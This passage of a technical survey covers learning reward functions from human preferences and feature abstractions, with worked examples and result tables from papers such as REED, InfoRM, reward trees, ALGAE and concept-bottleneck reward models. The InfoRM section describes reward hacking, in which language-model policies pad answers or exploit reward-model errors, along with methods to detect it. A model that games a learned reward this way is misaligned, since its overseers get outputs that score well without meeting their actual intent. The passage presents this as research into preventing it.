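### Whether REED needs a tenth of the labels

The scores below are normalised returns averaged over training, with a synthetic teacher that made no mistakes.

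| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | Distillation REED | Contrastive REED | Meta-Reward-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 50 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Walker-walk | 500 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Quadruped-walk | 50 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.31 or 0.83 | 0.83 (doubtful) |
| Quadruped-walk | 500 | 0.56 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Cheetah-run | 50 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Cheetah-run | 500 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.80 |

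Metcalf and colleagues report conflicting results for Quadruped-walk with 50 labels. In their main results, contrastive REED scores 0.31 and Meta-Reward-Net scores 0.83. In their appendix, contrastive REED scores 0.83, which matches the 83% they claim for their method in the abstract. Both 0.83 scores have a standard deviation of 0.12, so the same number may have been entered in the wrong column. If so, Meta-Reward-Net's apparent lead on this task is an error.

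According to the abstract, REED with 50 labels performs as well as existing methods with 500. Distillation REED with 50 labels averages 0.65 on the three tasks, while PEBBLE with 500 averages 0.72. Contrastive REED averages either 0.72 or 0.54, depending on which quadruped result is correct. With ten runs per score, the 0.07 gap between Distillation REED and PEBBLE could be due to chance, so the claim is roughly right for PEBBLE. It is wrong for Meta-Reward-Net, the best existing method, which averages 0.89 with 500 labels.

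The saving in labels also varies by task. To match the score distillation REED reaches with 50 labels, PEBBLE would need about 170 on Cheetah-run, 370 on Walker-walk and 650 on Quadruped-walk, or between 3.5 and 13 times as many. These estimates are interpolated from PEBBLE's scores at other label counts.

Metcalf and colleagues write that the benefits are especially large when some labels are wrong. Their results with 500 labels only partly support this. Averaged over the three tasks, contrastive REED leads PEBBLE by 0.26 with the perfect teacher and by 0.22 with the Stoc teacher, which answers with Bradley–Terry probabilities. With the Mistake teacher, which gets 10% of the answers wrong, the lead shrinks to 0.08, and PEBBLE does better on Cheetah-run.

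It isn't clear that predicting the next state helps on the robot-arm tasks. As a control, Metcalf and colleagues trained a reward model that encodes states and actions separately, as REED does, but never predicts the next state. They conclude that this change of architecture has no meaningful effect, which fits the locomotion results. But on Button Press and Sweep Into, averaged over four label counts and six teachers, the control scored 0.52, compared with 0.49 for contrastive REED and 0.43 for PEBBLE. The architecture alone could therefore explain REED's whole gain over PEBBLE on these two tasks.

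### What a dynamics encoder may drop

REED's training favours features that help predict the next encoding, such as joint angles, speeds and contacts. Rewards in locomotion benchmarks depend mostly on speed and posture, which these features describe, so the encoder suits these tasks well.

A teacher may care about something that has no effect on movement. Suppose a robot carries mugs, and the teacher wants it to handle a family heirloom more slowly than the other mugs. If the heirloom weighs the same as the rest, it moves the same way, so the distillation loss is just as low when the encoding leaves out which mug it is.

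The contrastive loss can preserve such a static property because the robot still holds the same mug at the next step. If there are four equally common mugs and 128 candidates from different episodes, knowing the mug rules out about 96 of them. But if the joint positions already identify the right candidate, knowing the mug helps little. If the heirloom never appears in the stored experience, the encoder can't learn to recognise it from either loss. These consequences follow from the form of the losses, and the benchmark tasks don't test them.

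An encoder trained with either loss may leave out unpredictable events. If a child sometimes runs into the room, nothing in the current state predicts when, so encoding the child's arrival doesn't help the prediction. Training on the labels could restore a missing feature by changing the encoder, but only if the labelled segments show that feature often enough, and with 50 labels they may never show it.

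The bisimulation objective in the previous section keeps states apart when their predicted rewards differ. This is only a partial safeguard, because those predictions come from the same few labels.

### Asking people which behaviours are alike

SIRL (Similarity-based Implicit Representation Learning), by Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), instead relies on people to judge which behaviours are similar. According to Metcalf and colleagues, it adds a contrastive objective that gives similar encodings to behaviours people consider similar, which requires extra answers from people.

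For example, a program could show three clips of a robot carrying a mug and ask which two are most alike. If a person picks the two in which the mug comes similarly close to a laptop, training moves the encodings of those two clips together and the third away. The encoder then preserves the distance to the laptop, even if that distance has no effect on how the arm moves. It could also learn to preserve information about the heirloom if people consider it when they judge similarity.

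People may overlook a difference when judging whether clips are similar but care about it when choosing the better one. For example, two clips may look alike except that in one the mug touches the laptop for an instant. An encoder trained to merge them would make it harder for the reward model to penalise the contact.

The similarity answers also add to the number of questions the teacher must answer. Each one is only slightly more informative than an ordinary comparison, since choosing one pair out of three gives at most 1.58 bits and a comparison gives at most 1 bit. The approach therefore reduces the teacher's work mainly when several tasks can share one encoder. If 300 similarity answers save 100 preference comparisons on each task, the savings equal the added answers after three tasks.

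### Altering states in ways that should not matter

State augmentation requires no extra answers. Verma and Kambhampati (2023) use it to teach the reward model to ignore irrelevant variation. In its simplest form, a program makes an altered copy of a state and adds a penalty when the two rewards differ:

penalty = (reward of the original − reward of the altered copy)²

If the rewards are 0.8 and 0.5, the penalty is 0.09. Alternatively, the program can alter both segments in a pair and reuse the teacher's answer. With ten altered copies of each pair, 100 labels yield 1,000 more training examples. These add no information about what the teacher wants, only the designer's judgment about which changes are harmless.

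A reward model trained on altered copies of comparisons that keep their original labels learns to ignore whatever the alterations change, but this training does not particularly push it to ignore anything else. Shifting a camera image by a few pixels is usually harmless. Changing the colours is harmless if the teacher cares about where a mug goes, but not if colour is what distinguishes an heirloom mug from the others. Adding a centimetre of noise to the robot arm's position could turn a near miss into a collision while leaving the label the same.

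Metcalf and colleagues ran a comparison on tasks where the reward model sees camera images. They trained an encoder to give the same encoding to an image and a copy with slightly different colour and cropping. The scores are averages over five label counts from 50 to 1,000.

| Task | PEBBLE | Altered images | Distillation REED | Contrastive REED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
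| Quadruped-walk | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Cheetah-run | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

Altered images helped on every task, but predicting the next state helped more. On Walker-walk with 50 labels, PEBBLE's score stayed at 0.06 with altered images, while contrastive REED reached 0.28. With 1,000 labels, PEBBLE's score rose from 0.11 to 0.46 with altered images, and contrastive REED reached 0.61. One likely reason is that ignoring small changes in colour doesn't help the reward model learn which movements have similar results. None of the methods learned Cheetah-run well from images.

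### Scene graphs

A scene graph describes a state by its objects and the relations between them, such as "the gripper holds the ball" or "the ball is above the hoop". In *A Dual Representation Framework for Robot Learning with Human Guidance*, Zhang, Bansal and colleagues turn these relations into a list of ones and zeros. All detailed states with the same list form a block. Like PRIOR's predicates, the relations come from a human expert, so this abstraction isn't learned from data. It is included here for comparison, because it preserves any relation the expert chooses, even if that relation does little to help predict movement.

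The robot keeps its detailed state and uses the graph only to decide when to ask and what to ask. Zhang and colleagues chose this design because merging states could remove information the policy needs.

Their first method uses evaluative feedback, in which a person marks single actions as good or bad. The program scores each block by its average error in predicting the feedback, plus a bonus for blocks with little feedback:

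score = average error + c × √(2 × ln N / N_block)

where N is the total number of answers so far and N_block is the number for this block. With c = 1 and 100 answers in total, the bonus is 1.52 for a block with four answers and 0.43 for a block with 50. The program asks for feedback only in the blocks with the highest scores. Without blocks, it couldn't count answers in this way, because a robot hardly ever returns to exactly the same position.

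In three simulated tasks, this method matched an agent that received feedback at every step while using 6.2%, 1.6% and 8.4% as much feedback. These figures don't apply to preference comparisons, because feedback at every step is a wasteful baseline and each answer judges a single action. The agent also received the task's own reward.

Six people per task then gave the feedback on two real-robot tasks. When the robot had to drop a ball into a hoop, the method needed feedback on 17% of the steps and did better than agents that requested it on 25% or 50%. Training took 46% less time than with the 50% agent.

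Zhang and colleagues' second method does use preference comparisons. The program cuts the robot's behaviour wherever the graph changes, so each segment stays within one block. It then looks for two segments whose blocks differ in exactly one relation. If the gripper holds the ball in both segments but the ball is above the hoop in only one, the person's choice between them mostly reflects the ball's position.

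Each answer updates a probability distribution over the weights of a reward that is linear in low-level features. With synthetic teachers and up to 60 questions, the cosine between the estimated and true weights reached about 0.8 or more on all three simulated tasks. The method did better than comparing random fragments of the same average length or segments from the same block, so the choice of pairs helped in addition to the cutting. It also did best on the two real-robot tasks, where human teachers answered about 25 questions.

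If the expert leaves out a relation, such as whether the gripper touches the laptop, the program never sets up a comparison to isolate it. The graph affects only the choice of questions, so some answers may still reveal the relation by accident.

### Compression in language models

Reward models for language models learn from comparisons of two answers to the same prompt. They usually have far more labels than reward models for robots, but they face a similar problem because many features of a text can explain the same preferences. People often prefer detailed answers, for example, so a reward model may learn to reward length. A policy trained on this model can earn high rewards by padding its answers. This is reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in the learned reward.

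Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, address this with an information bottleneck, which limits how much the encoding can contain. Unlike REED's encoder, this one learns from the labels. It aims to maximise

I(encoding; label) − β × I(answers; encoding | label)

where I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The first term measures how well the encoding predicts the preferred answer. The second is the compression term, which measures what else the encoding retains about the text. The number β sets the price of retaining it.

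Neither quantity can be computed exactly for long texts, so the program minimises a substitute:

total loss = cross-entropy loss + β × (cost of encoding A + cost of encoding B)

For each number in the encoding, the encoder produces a mean μ and a spread σ. The program draws a random value from that range, and a small network turns the drawn values into a reward. The cost is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1, which for each number is

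½ × (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

If μ is 0 and σ is 1 for every answer, the number is pure noise and the compression term is zero. Making the number informative increases the term, so it is a soft constraint on the encoding.

Suppose one number indicates whether an answer contains a dangerous error. Its standard deviation is 0.5, and its mean is 2 if there is an error and 0 if there isn't, so the penalty is 2.32 for an answer with an error and 0.32 for one without. If every comparison has an error in one of the two answers, and detecting it raises the predicted probability of the teacher's choice from 50% to 90%, the cross-entropy loss falls by 0.59. The penalties for the two answers add up to 2.64, so the number is worth keeping as long as β is below 0.22.

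If only one comparison in a hundred has such an error, the average benefit falls to 0.006. The average penalty falls only to 0.66, because the number must remain distinguishable from noise even when there is no error. The number is then worth keeping only if β is below 0.009. Compression therefore tends to drop features that rarely decide a comparison, even if they matter a great deal when they do.

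Compression can also keep features that are bad reasons for a preference. If response length predicts the labels and nothing else in the encoding predicts them equally well, length is worth encoding. Compression removes it only when other features, such as the amount of relevant detail, make it redundant.

### What compression improved

In a simulation, Miao and colleagues used a large reward model as the teacher and trained smaller ones on its preference labels. With the standard reward model, the learned reward kept rising during policy training while the teacher's score began to fall. With InfoRM, both kept rising, even when 25% of the labels were wrong. This was a hard test, although the labels came from a model rather than people.

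Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, extended the tests to four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On four benchmarks unlike the training data, InfoRM predicted preferences more accurately than the standard reward model, by an average of 2.0 percentage points. On data like the training data, the average gain was 0.3 points, and accuracy fell slightly for two of the four models. One would expect this pattern if compression mainly removes features that predict preferences only in the training data.

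The effect on the trained policies was larger. GPT-4 compared the two policies' answers to requests for help. With Llama2-7B, the InfoRM policy won 58.5% of the comparisons and the standard policy won 13.9%, with ties in the rest. With Llama3-8B, the figures were 40.5% and 20.1%.

A simple remedy also exists for the standard method: penalising the policy for drifting too far from the model it started as. On prompts that test for harmful answers, the standard reward model with this penalty beat InfoRM without the penalty for two of the four language models. With Qwen2.5-7B, for example, GPT-4 judged the standard model's answers better in 37.8% of cases and InfoRM's better in 29.7%.

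Miao and colleagues report that policies trained with InfoRM give shorter answers, which they take as evidence that compression filters out information about length. They also report that these policies refuse fewer harmless requests. Both findings are about the policy's behaviour, so they are only indirect evidence of what the encoding leaves out. A more direct test would train another network to predict an answer's length from its encoding and check whether compression makes this harder.

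InfoRM still allowed some reward hacking on the harmlessness prompts. To reduce it, Miao and colleagues measured how far each answer's encoding was from the encodings of the starting model's answers, relative to their normal spread in that direction. A shift of 0.3 counts as three units where the spread is 0.1, but as only 0.3 units where the spread is 1. Answers that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking were usually far from the starting model's answers, and lowering the reward for larger distances improved the results further. This pattern was not reliable in the standard reward model's encodings.

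The distance measures only how unusual an encoding is, so an excellent answer of a new kind could also get a penalty. It also misses anything compression has removed. If the encoding doesn't record whether a statement is true, a policy that makes up facts produces the same encodings as an honest one and gets the same reward and penalty.

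## Abstractions built from named features

The encodings in the previous section are lists of unnamed numbers, so a person can't easily tell what they leave out. Other methods build the abstraction from features that people can name, such as the distance to the goal or whether a laptop is nearby. PRIOR's predicates also have names, but they affect only its priors. In most of the methods below, the reward or the policy depends only on the named features, so more teaching can't make up for a missing feature, but a person can read the list and notice that it's missing.

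### How a reward tree grows

A reward tree sorts states and actions with a series of yes-or-no tests, each of which compares one feature with a threshold. One test might be whether the goal is at least 5.84 units away. The answers lead to a leaf of the tree, and everything in the same leaf gets the same reward. Each leaf is therefore a block. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, build the tree from comparisons of whole episodes:

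1. The teacher says which of two episodes is better and how clear the difference is. The program treats this answer as a probability.
2. The program estimates a total score for each episode from all the answers.
3. It divides each total equally among the episode's steps. The reward of a block is the average share of all the steps that fall in it.
4. It splits one block in two, choosing the block, feature and threshold that most reduce the spread of the shares within blocks. It repeats this until the tree reaches a maximum size.
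5. It prunes the tree by undoing the splits one at a time, and keeps the size with the smallest sum of prediction error and a fixed charge per leaf.

Step 2 uses Thurstone's model, which is similar to the Bradley–Terry model but uses a bell curve to turn score gaps into probabilities. A probability of 84% corresponds to a gap of about 1. Suppose the teacher prefers episode A to B, B to C and A to C, each with a probability of 84%. The three gaps can't all be 1, because the gap between A and C must equal the sum of the other two. The program picks the scores with the smallest total squared error, giving A 0.67, B 0 and C −0.67.

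As an example of steps 3 and 4, suppose two episodes of ten steps each have totals of 10 and −10, so their steps have shares of 1 and −1. If a block contains eight steps from the better episode and two from the worse one, its reward is (8 × 1 − 2 × 1) / 10 = 0.6. The squared differences between the shares and this reward add up to 8 × 0.4² + 2 × 1.6² = 6.4. A split that separates the two episodes' steps would reduce this sum to zero, so the program would choose it over any split that leaves them mixed.

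On the 8×8 grid, a tree could cut the columns into groups of three, three and two, and the rows in the same way. This gives nine blocks, the same number as the edge and corner predicates give, but loses 11% of the reward's variation, compared with 42% for the predicates. The program has to find these cuts from the teacher's answers, whereas the edge and corner predicates don't require any answers.

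The tree also records how much the shares vary within each block. The program uses this variation to choose its questions, favouring episodes whose total would be high if the uncertain rewards turned out to be high. The answers help correct overestimated rewards, which a policy would otherwise exploit.

### What reward trees learned from 600 labels

Bewley and Lecue used 600 to 620 labels per task, which they equate to about an hour of human time. In one set of experiments, the teachers compared recorded episodes from an agent that had trained on the true reward. A second agent then trained on the tree's rewards.

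| Task | Synthetic teacher | 62 people |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | As good as training on the true reward | Slightly worse than with the synthetic teacher |
| Landing a spacecraft | Slightly worse than training on the true reward | Slightly worse than with the synthetic teacher |
| Driving a car to a goal | As good as training on the true reward | Failed |
| Crossing a maze to reach food | Slightly worse than training on the true reward | Failed |

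The 62 people answered through a survey, and the program pooled their answers. Bewley and Lecue attribute the two failures to causal confusion, in which the tree rewards something that merely accompanies success. Most recorded episodes that reached the upper third of the maze went on to the food, so the tree gave the whole upper third a high reward. The agent crossed most of the maze and could then collect that reward without continuing to the food.

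Equal shares cause this problem because they can't separate two events that always occur together. But the synthetic teacher judged episodes from the same recordings, and its trees worked, so the recordings can't fully explain the failures. Differences in how people judged the episodes probably contributed.

The car's tree had only eight leaves, so Bewley and Lecue could see what had gone wrong by reading it. The tree correctly rewarded being close to the goal, giving 0.61 per step. But it also penalised leaving a narrow corridor straight ahead of the starting point, and gave 0.25 per step for staying in that corridor while facing away from a distant goal. The car always started facing right, so most successful recordings showed it driving straight ahead to a goal on that side.

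One episode in which the car reached the goal earned about 63 in total under this tree. Another, in which the car drove straight ahead although the goal was behind it, earned about 51. The agent had little to gain from turning around, and it never learned to do so reliably. A neural network could have learned the same mistake, but nobody could have found it by reading its weights.

In another experiment, one person labelled episodes while the agent was still learning. When the labels covered only the first 100 episodes, the agent's true performance later declined. The spacecraft's tree, for example, rewarded a low altitude at any speed, so the agent crashed. Bewley and Lecue then spread the same number of labels over 190 episodes for the spacecraft and 300 for the maze. The new spacecraft tree penalised fast descents, and both agents performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true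 reward. Christiano and colleagues had seen the same problem when they gathered labels only at the start.

None of the trees learned from people's preferences tested the agent's action. Bewley and Lecue hesitate to generalise from this, but it suggests that a reward model for such tasks might need only the state, and so would have fewer distinctions to learn.

### Trees compared with neural networks

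Those experiments compared trees with the true reward, not with a neural network trained on the same labels, so they don't show whether trees need fewer comparisons than neural networks do. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of reward model on three tasks in which an agent steers a simulated jet in relation to another aircraft. It describes trees with about 20 leaves as "broadly competitive" with neural networks and robust to limited or corrupted data. At least on these tasks, restricting the reward to a few readable blocks didn't hurt performance much.

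They also changed how the tree grows. The original rule for splits depends only on how much the shares vary, so it can choose a split that doesn't help predict the teacher's answers. The new rule picks the split that most reduces the number of wrong predictions, and it did better on most measures. The program also regrows the tree from scratch after each update, because the original version got stuck with poor trees after making early splits based on a few labels.

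A third change sets the constant offset, which equal-length comparisons can't determine. Bewley and colleagues shift the estimated totals so that either the lowest or the highest is zero, which makes all rewards positive or all negative. The designer therefore chooses the sign, whereas in PRIOR it depends on the details of training.

The rewards are also easy to trace. In *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (2023), as in the earlier versions, a leaf's reward is an average over the steps that fall in it. Anyone who doubts a reward can look up which episodes contributed and how many steps each spent in the leaf.

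### Letting a language model choose the features

A reward tree selects features from a list that someone has prepared. In a cluttered room, that list could contain hundreds of objects and properties, most of them irrelevant to any given task. Language-guided abstraction (LGA) uses a language model to shorten it. Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, describe three steps:

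1. A captioner, a program that describes images in words, lists the objects in the scene and their properties.
2. A language model receives this list and the instruction, such as "throw away the can", and selects the features that matter for the task.
3. The program removes everything else from the robot's input. If the input is an image, it can keep a mask that marks the pixels of the relevant objects with ones and all other pixels with zeros.

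A robot that has learned to pick up a cup can do the same in a room with different furniture, because its policy's input leaves out the furniture. The language model supplies knowledge that the robot would otherwise have to learn from many examples.

The method fails when the instruction leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose someone wants the can thrown away but also wants the robot to keep away from electronics. The instruction mentions only the can, so the language model leaves the drill on the floor out of the abstract state. Rooms with and without the drill then produce the same abstract state, so the policy has to act the same way in both.

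More examples don't solve this problem. The policy learns from demonstrations by minimising the squared difference between its actions and the person's. If the person detours one metre around the drill in ten demonstrations and walks straight ahead in ten others without a drill, the best single prediction is a detour of half a metre. This might be too close to the drill, and it is unnecessary when there is none.

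### Inferring the wish behind a change in behaviour

Peng and colleagues fix this by looking for demonstrations that the abstraction can't explain. If two demonstrations start from the same abstract state but differ by more than a set distance, their program infers that the person has a hidden preference. It then gives GPT-4 the captions of both scenes and tells it that the person behaved differently in them. GPT-4 lists possible preferences and assigns a probability to each.

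The program then uses the entropy of these probabilities, which is higher when they are more evenly spread, to decide whether to ask the person. With three candidates at 80%, 10% and 10%, the entropy is 0.64 (using natural logarithms), below the threshold of 1.0, so the program accepts the most likely candidate. At 40%, 30% and 30%, the entropy is 1.09, so the program asks the person to describe the preference. Finally, the language model selects the features again with the preference added to the instruction.

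This method learns from demonstrations, not preference comparisons, and trains a policy to imitate the person directly, without learning a reward function. Its results are therefore evidence about how well a language model can choose features, but don't show how many comparisons such features would save.

Peng and colleagues used nine simulated scenarios to test the version that never asks the person. The scenarios covered three robot-arm tasks with three hidden preferences each, such as sweeping food around a stove only when the stove is hot. Each scenario had 20 demonstrations, half with the relevant feature and half without. This version tended to succeed more often than the original LGA and a policy with no abstraction, but the difference was statistically significant in only four scenarios. Each test used only five scenes, so the results for the other five scenarios are inconclusive.

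Twelve people then tested the version that asks the user. They described preferences that a language model can't guess, such as their favourite food. Policies that used these descriptions did better than policies based on the model's best guess. Participants also found that describing a preference took less effort and was less frustrating than correcting the model's list of relevant features by hand. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this is unsurprising, because the full list contained up to 48 objects and 17 colours and textures.

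On a real Spot robot, the method generalised beyond the objects in the demonstrations. The person walked the robot around a drill but straight across a shirt, and the robot later avoided a laptop and walked across a pair of trousers. Most failures occurred because the captioner could not describe an object it had detected, so that feature never reached the language model.

The program also gives the language model no information about how the behaviour changed. If the person passes one metre from the drill, the model can infer that the drill matters but not how far away the robot should stay. Peng and colleagues name this as a limitation and suggest learning rewards as a next step.

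### Adding missing features one at a time

ALGAE takes that step, although it still learns from demonstrations. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, start with a short list of features and a reward that is a weighted sum of them. Their program repeats a loop:

1. It fits the weights to the demonstrations.
2. It computes the best behaviour under this reward.
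3. It shows GPT-4o this behaviour next to a demonstration, says which of the two is correct, and asks for one feature that explains the difference.
4. GPT-4o writes code that computes the new feature, and the program adds the feature to the list.
5. The program fits the weights again, and stops if the resulting behaviour is close enough to the demonstration.

Suppose a robot arm carries a cup of coffee to a table, and the reward includes only the distance to the destination. The best behaviour under this reward is to move in a straight line, which passes over a laptop, but the person guided the cup around it. Comparing the two paths suggests that the missing feature is distance from the laptop. The program uses the behaviour to show the language model what the current reward lacks, because weights alone would be harder for the model to interpret.

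The results below are for tests in which the relevant object had moved since the demonstrations. A score of 1 means the best possible behaviour under the true reward, and 0 means the worst.

| How the reward gets its features | Three grid tasks | Four robot-arm tasks |
|---|---|---|
| ALGAE, one missing feature at a time | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Language model proposes all features at once | 0.83 | 0.52 |
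| Language model proposes features and weights | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Raw state, no named features | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Random behaviour | 0.56 | 0.37 |

The reward learned from the raw state performed no better than random behaviour, which shows that a few demonstrations provide little information without an abstraction. Asking for all features at once produced many irrelevant ones, and a weight for each then had to be learned from the demonstrations. Adding features only when the reward fails keeps the list short.

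Peng and colleagues write that ALGAE did better than the alternatives for every feature. But when the robot had to keep the cup away from a person who had moved, ALGAE and the version in which the language model also chose the weights both scored 0.53. On the Spot robot, with three demonstrations per task, ALGAE outperformed that version by more than it had in simulation, because the cluttered room gave the language model more irrelevant objects to include.

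In the simulated experiments, the last step of the loop decided whether two behaviours were close enough by measuring them with the true features, including the ones ALGAE was supposed to discover. A real robot wouldn't have this information. In a home, a person would have to judge whether the robot's behaviour was right, which would add to the work of teaching it. ALGAE also works only when the language model treats the wanted feature as plausible. If a person has an unusual reason for a detour, the robot might learn a reward based on a more common one.

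### Asking which feature decided

The program can ask the teacher the reason for a choice instead of having a language model guess it. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun et al., 2024) adds two kinds of questions to ordinary preference comparisons. In its main example, the teacher compares two mushrooms that differ in six features, such as colour, smell and weight. The teacher says which mushroom is better overall, which is better on each feature, and which features mattered for the choice.

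With six features, the additional answers can provide considerably more information than a bare comparison:

| What the teacher answers | Maximum information |
|---|---|
| Which mushroom is better | 1 bit |
| Which is better, and which single feature decided it | 3.6 bits |
| Which is better, and which set of features mattered | 7.0 bits |

These are upper limits, reached only if all answers are equally likely. Suppose exactly one feature matters and the program doesn't know which one or which direction is better. This leaves 12 possible reward functions. A comparison alone can rule out at most half of them, so the program needs at least four well-chosen comparisons to identify the right one. If the two mushrooms differ in every feature and the teacher also names the feature that decided the choice, a single answer is enough.

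The program learns from the feature-by-feature preferences by adding a second cross-entropy loss, which applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the rewards of single features. With the list of important features, it treats every feature the teacher didn't mention as irrelevant to the choice, so it can swap those features between the two mushrooms and keep the teacher's answer. If the teacher mentions two of the six features, the other four can be swapped in 15 ways, which turns one label into 16 training examples.

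The swaps work like a soft constraint. If mushroom A is heavier and wins, and a copy of A with B's lighter weight also wins, the two examples fit best when weight has no effect on the reward. Swapping therefore pushes the effect of unmentioned features on the reward toward zero. This is a mistake if the teacher cares about weight but didn't think it worth mentioning. Peng and colleagues limit this error by swapping only the two values in the pair, rather than assuming that the feature never matters.

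With a synthetic teacher, the combined method learned an accurate reward from fewer comparisons than the standard method. The advantage was largest when only one of the six features mattered, which is also when the swaps create the most examples. In a second test, Peng and colleagues used people's written descriptions of their flight preferences, such as "american or delta prefered". GPT-4 extracted the relevant features from them. Although the descriptions were often vague, the method again needed fewer comparisons.

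Detailed answers still may not be worthwhile if they take much longer to give. Peng and colleagues compared three groups of 12 people, each of whom answered 30 questions about mushrooms. People who gave only feature-by-feature preferences took significantly longer than people who gave bare comparisons. People who also described the important features did not take significantly longer, even though they had more to answer. With groups this small, that odd result may reflect differences between the participants, so it is weak evidence that the additional questions add little time.

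The researchers also gave participants a reward function to use instead of their own tastes, and taught them to calculate each mushroom's score from it, so the participants knew exactly which features mattered. People with real preferences may not know why they prefer one option, or may prefer it as a whole. Peng and colleagues mention someone who prefers footballs to basketballs without caring about size, colour or bounce.

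The method also hasn't been tested on credit assignment over time, because each comparison is between two single items. When a person compares two clips of a robot, the explanation "it went too close to the laptop" identifies the feature but not the moment. A program could find the moment if the feature had a value at every step, as distance to the laptop does.

### Named criteria for language-model rewards

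Reward models for language models can use named features too. A concept bottleneck is a network that first predicts scores for named concepts and then computes its output from those scores alone. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, use ten concepts: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. The reward is

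reward = w₁ × c₁ + w₂ × c₂ + … + w₁₀ × c₁₀

where c₁ to c₁₀ are the answer's scores. The weights depend on the prompt, so the same concept can matter more for some requests than for others.

For example, suppose answer A scores 0.4 higher than answer B on correctness and 0.6 lower on readability. If the weights on these concepts are 2 and 0.5 for a medical question, A's reward is 0.5 higher and the Bradley–Terry model predicts a 62% probability that the teacher prefers A. If the weights are reversed for a bedtime story request, A's reward is 1.0 lower and the probability falls to 27%. In both cases, a person can see which concept outweighed the other.

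Besides the usual preference comparison, the bottleneck needs someone to label which of the two answers is more helpful, which is more truthful and so on. Labelling everything takes 11 labels per pair instead of one. Laguna and colleagues reduce this number with active learning, in which the program chooses the pair and the concept to ask about.

Their best rule chooses the question with the highest expected information gain, which is high when plausible versions of the model make different predictions. Suppose two equally plausible versions give probabilities of 90% and 10% that answer A is more truthful. The average prediction is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each version alone has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The expected gain is the difference, 0.53 bits. If both versions predict 50%, the gain is zero because the answer wouldn't favour either version.

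With this rule, the model learned to predict the concept labels faster than with randomly chosen questions. A simpler rule, choosing the concepts with the most variable scores, made little difference. GPT-4o provided the concept labels, so the experiment measured agreement with another language model rather than with people.

Preference accuracy was about the same whichever rule chose the questions. Better concept scores therefore made the reward easier to interpret but did not noticeably improve its predictions of which answer would be preferred. In the mushroom experiments, by contrast, naming the relevant features reduced the number of comparisons needed, possibly because those features were exact inputs to the true reward, whereas the model has to learn to judge truthfulness or coherence.

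Laguna and colleagues also found that additional concept labels didn't help when the underlying language model had probably been trained on the same dataset and its internal representations already correlated strongly with the concepts. They raise a similar concern about ArmoRM, an earlier reward model that scores answers on several named objectives and combines the scores with weights that depend on the prompt. ArmoRM builds on a language model trained on the same preference data, which makes it hard to tell how much the named objectives contribute. Its concept labels also come from different datasets, some of which define nearly the same concept twice.

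The main results of Laguna and colleagues compare different ways of choosing labels, but not the bottleneck with an ordinary reward model, so they don't show how much accuracy is lost by using only ten concepts. In principle, the loss could be large for preferences outside the list. If two answers have the same ten scores but only one is funny, the model predicts a probability of 50% however consistently people choose the funny one. A broad concept such as helpfulness may keep the loss small in practice, because it can cover almost any reason for preferring an answer. But a high helpfulness score then explains little about why people preferred the answer.

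## Prior distributions over reward weights

Once the features have names, the program still has to learn how much each one matters to the teacher. The methods in this section mostly use priors in the strict Bayesian sense, as probability distributions over the possible weights, which makes it possible to calculate which question is worth asking next and how many extra answers a wrong assumption will require. Penalty-style priors such as PRIOR's instead push a neural network toward some property during training.

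### From answers to odds

Suppose the reward of a segment is a weighted sum of its features, such as the robot's distance from a laptop, each added up over the segment's steps. The program doesn't know the weights, w. The methods below usually limit the length of the weight vector (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) to 1. The program updates its prior over weight vectors by multiplying in the probability of each answer:

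P(w | answers) ∝ P(w) × P(answer 1 | w) × P(answer 2 | w) × …

The left side is the posterior, the distribution after the answers, and P(w) is the prior.

In a simple example, a robot arm carries a cup of coffee past a person. The only unknown is the weight on its distance from the person, which is +0.5 if the teacher wants the robot to keep away and −0.5 if the teacher wants it close. The program shows the teacher two segments that are alike except that their total distances differ by 2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the teacher picks the more distant segment with a probability of 73.1% if the weight is +0.5 and 26.9% if it is −0.5. The ratio of these probabilities is e, or about 2.72, so each choice of the more distant segment multiplies the odds of +0.5 by e, and each choice of the closer one divides them by e.

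If the true weight is +0.5 and the prior odds are even, one correct answer is enough to favour it. If the prior odds are 9 to 1 against it, three correct answers are needed.

| Correct answers | Probability of the true weight, starting from even odds | Starting from 9 to 1 against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 73% | 23% |
| 2 | 88% | 45% |
| 3 | 95% | 69% |

A wrong answer cancels a correct one, and this teacher gives wrong answers 27% of the time. It therefore takes an average of 2.2 answers for correct answers to outnumber wrong ones by one, and 6.5 for them to outnumber wrong ones by three.

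A prior can favour the wrong value by much more than 9 to 1. If the prior is a normal distribution centred on −0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the true value is five standard deviations away, and its density is about 270,000 times lower than the density at −0.5. Reversing this would take 13 more correct answers than wrong ones.

### Choosing the next question

The program can choose comparisons by expected information gain, the measure Laguna and colleagues used to choose concept labels:

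information gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(prediction)

where every plausible weight vector makes its own prediction of the answer and H is the entropy in bits. The posterior has no simple formula, so the program draws a sample of weight vectors from it and averages over the sample.

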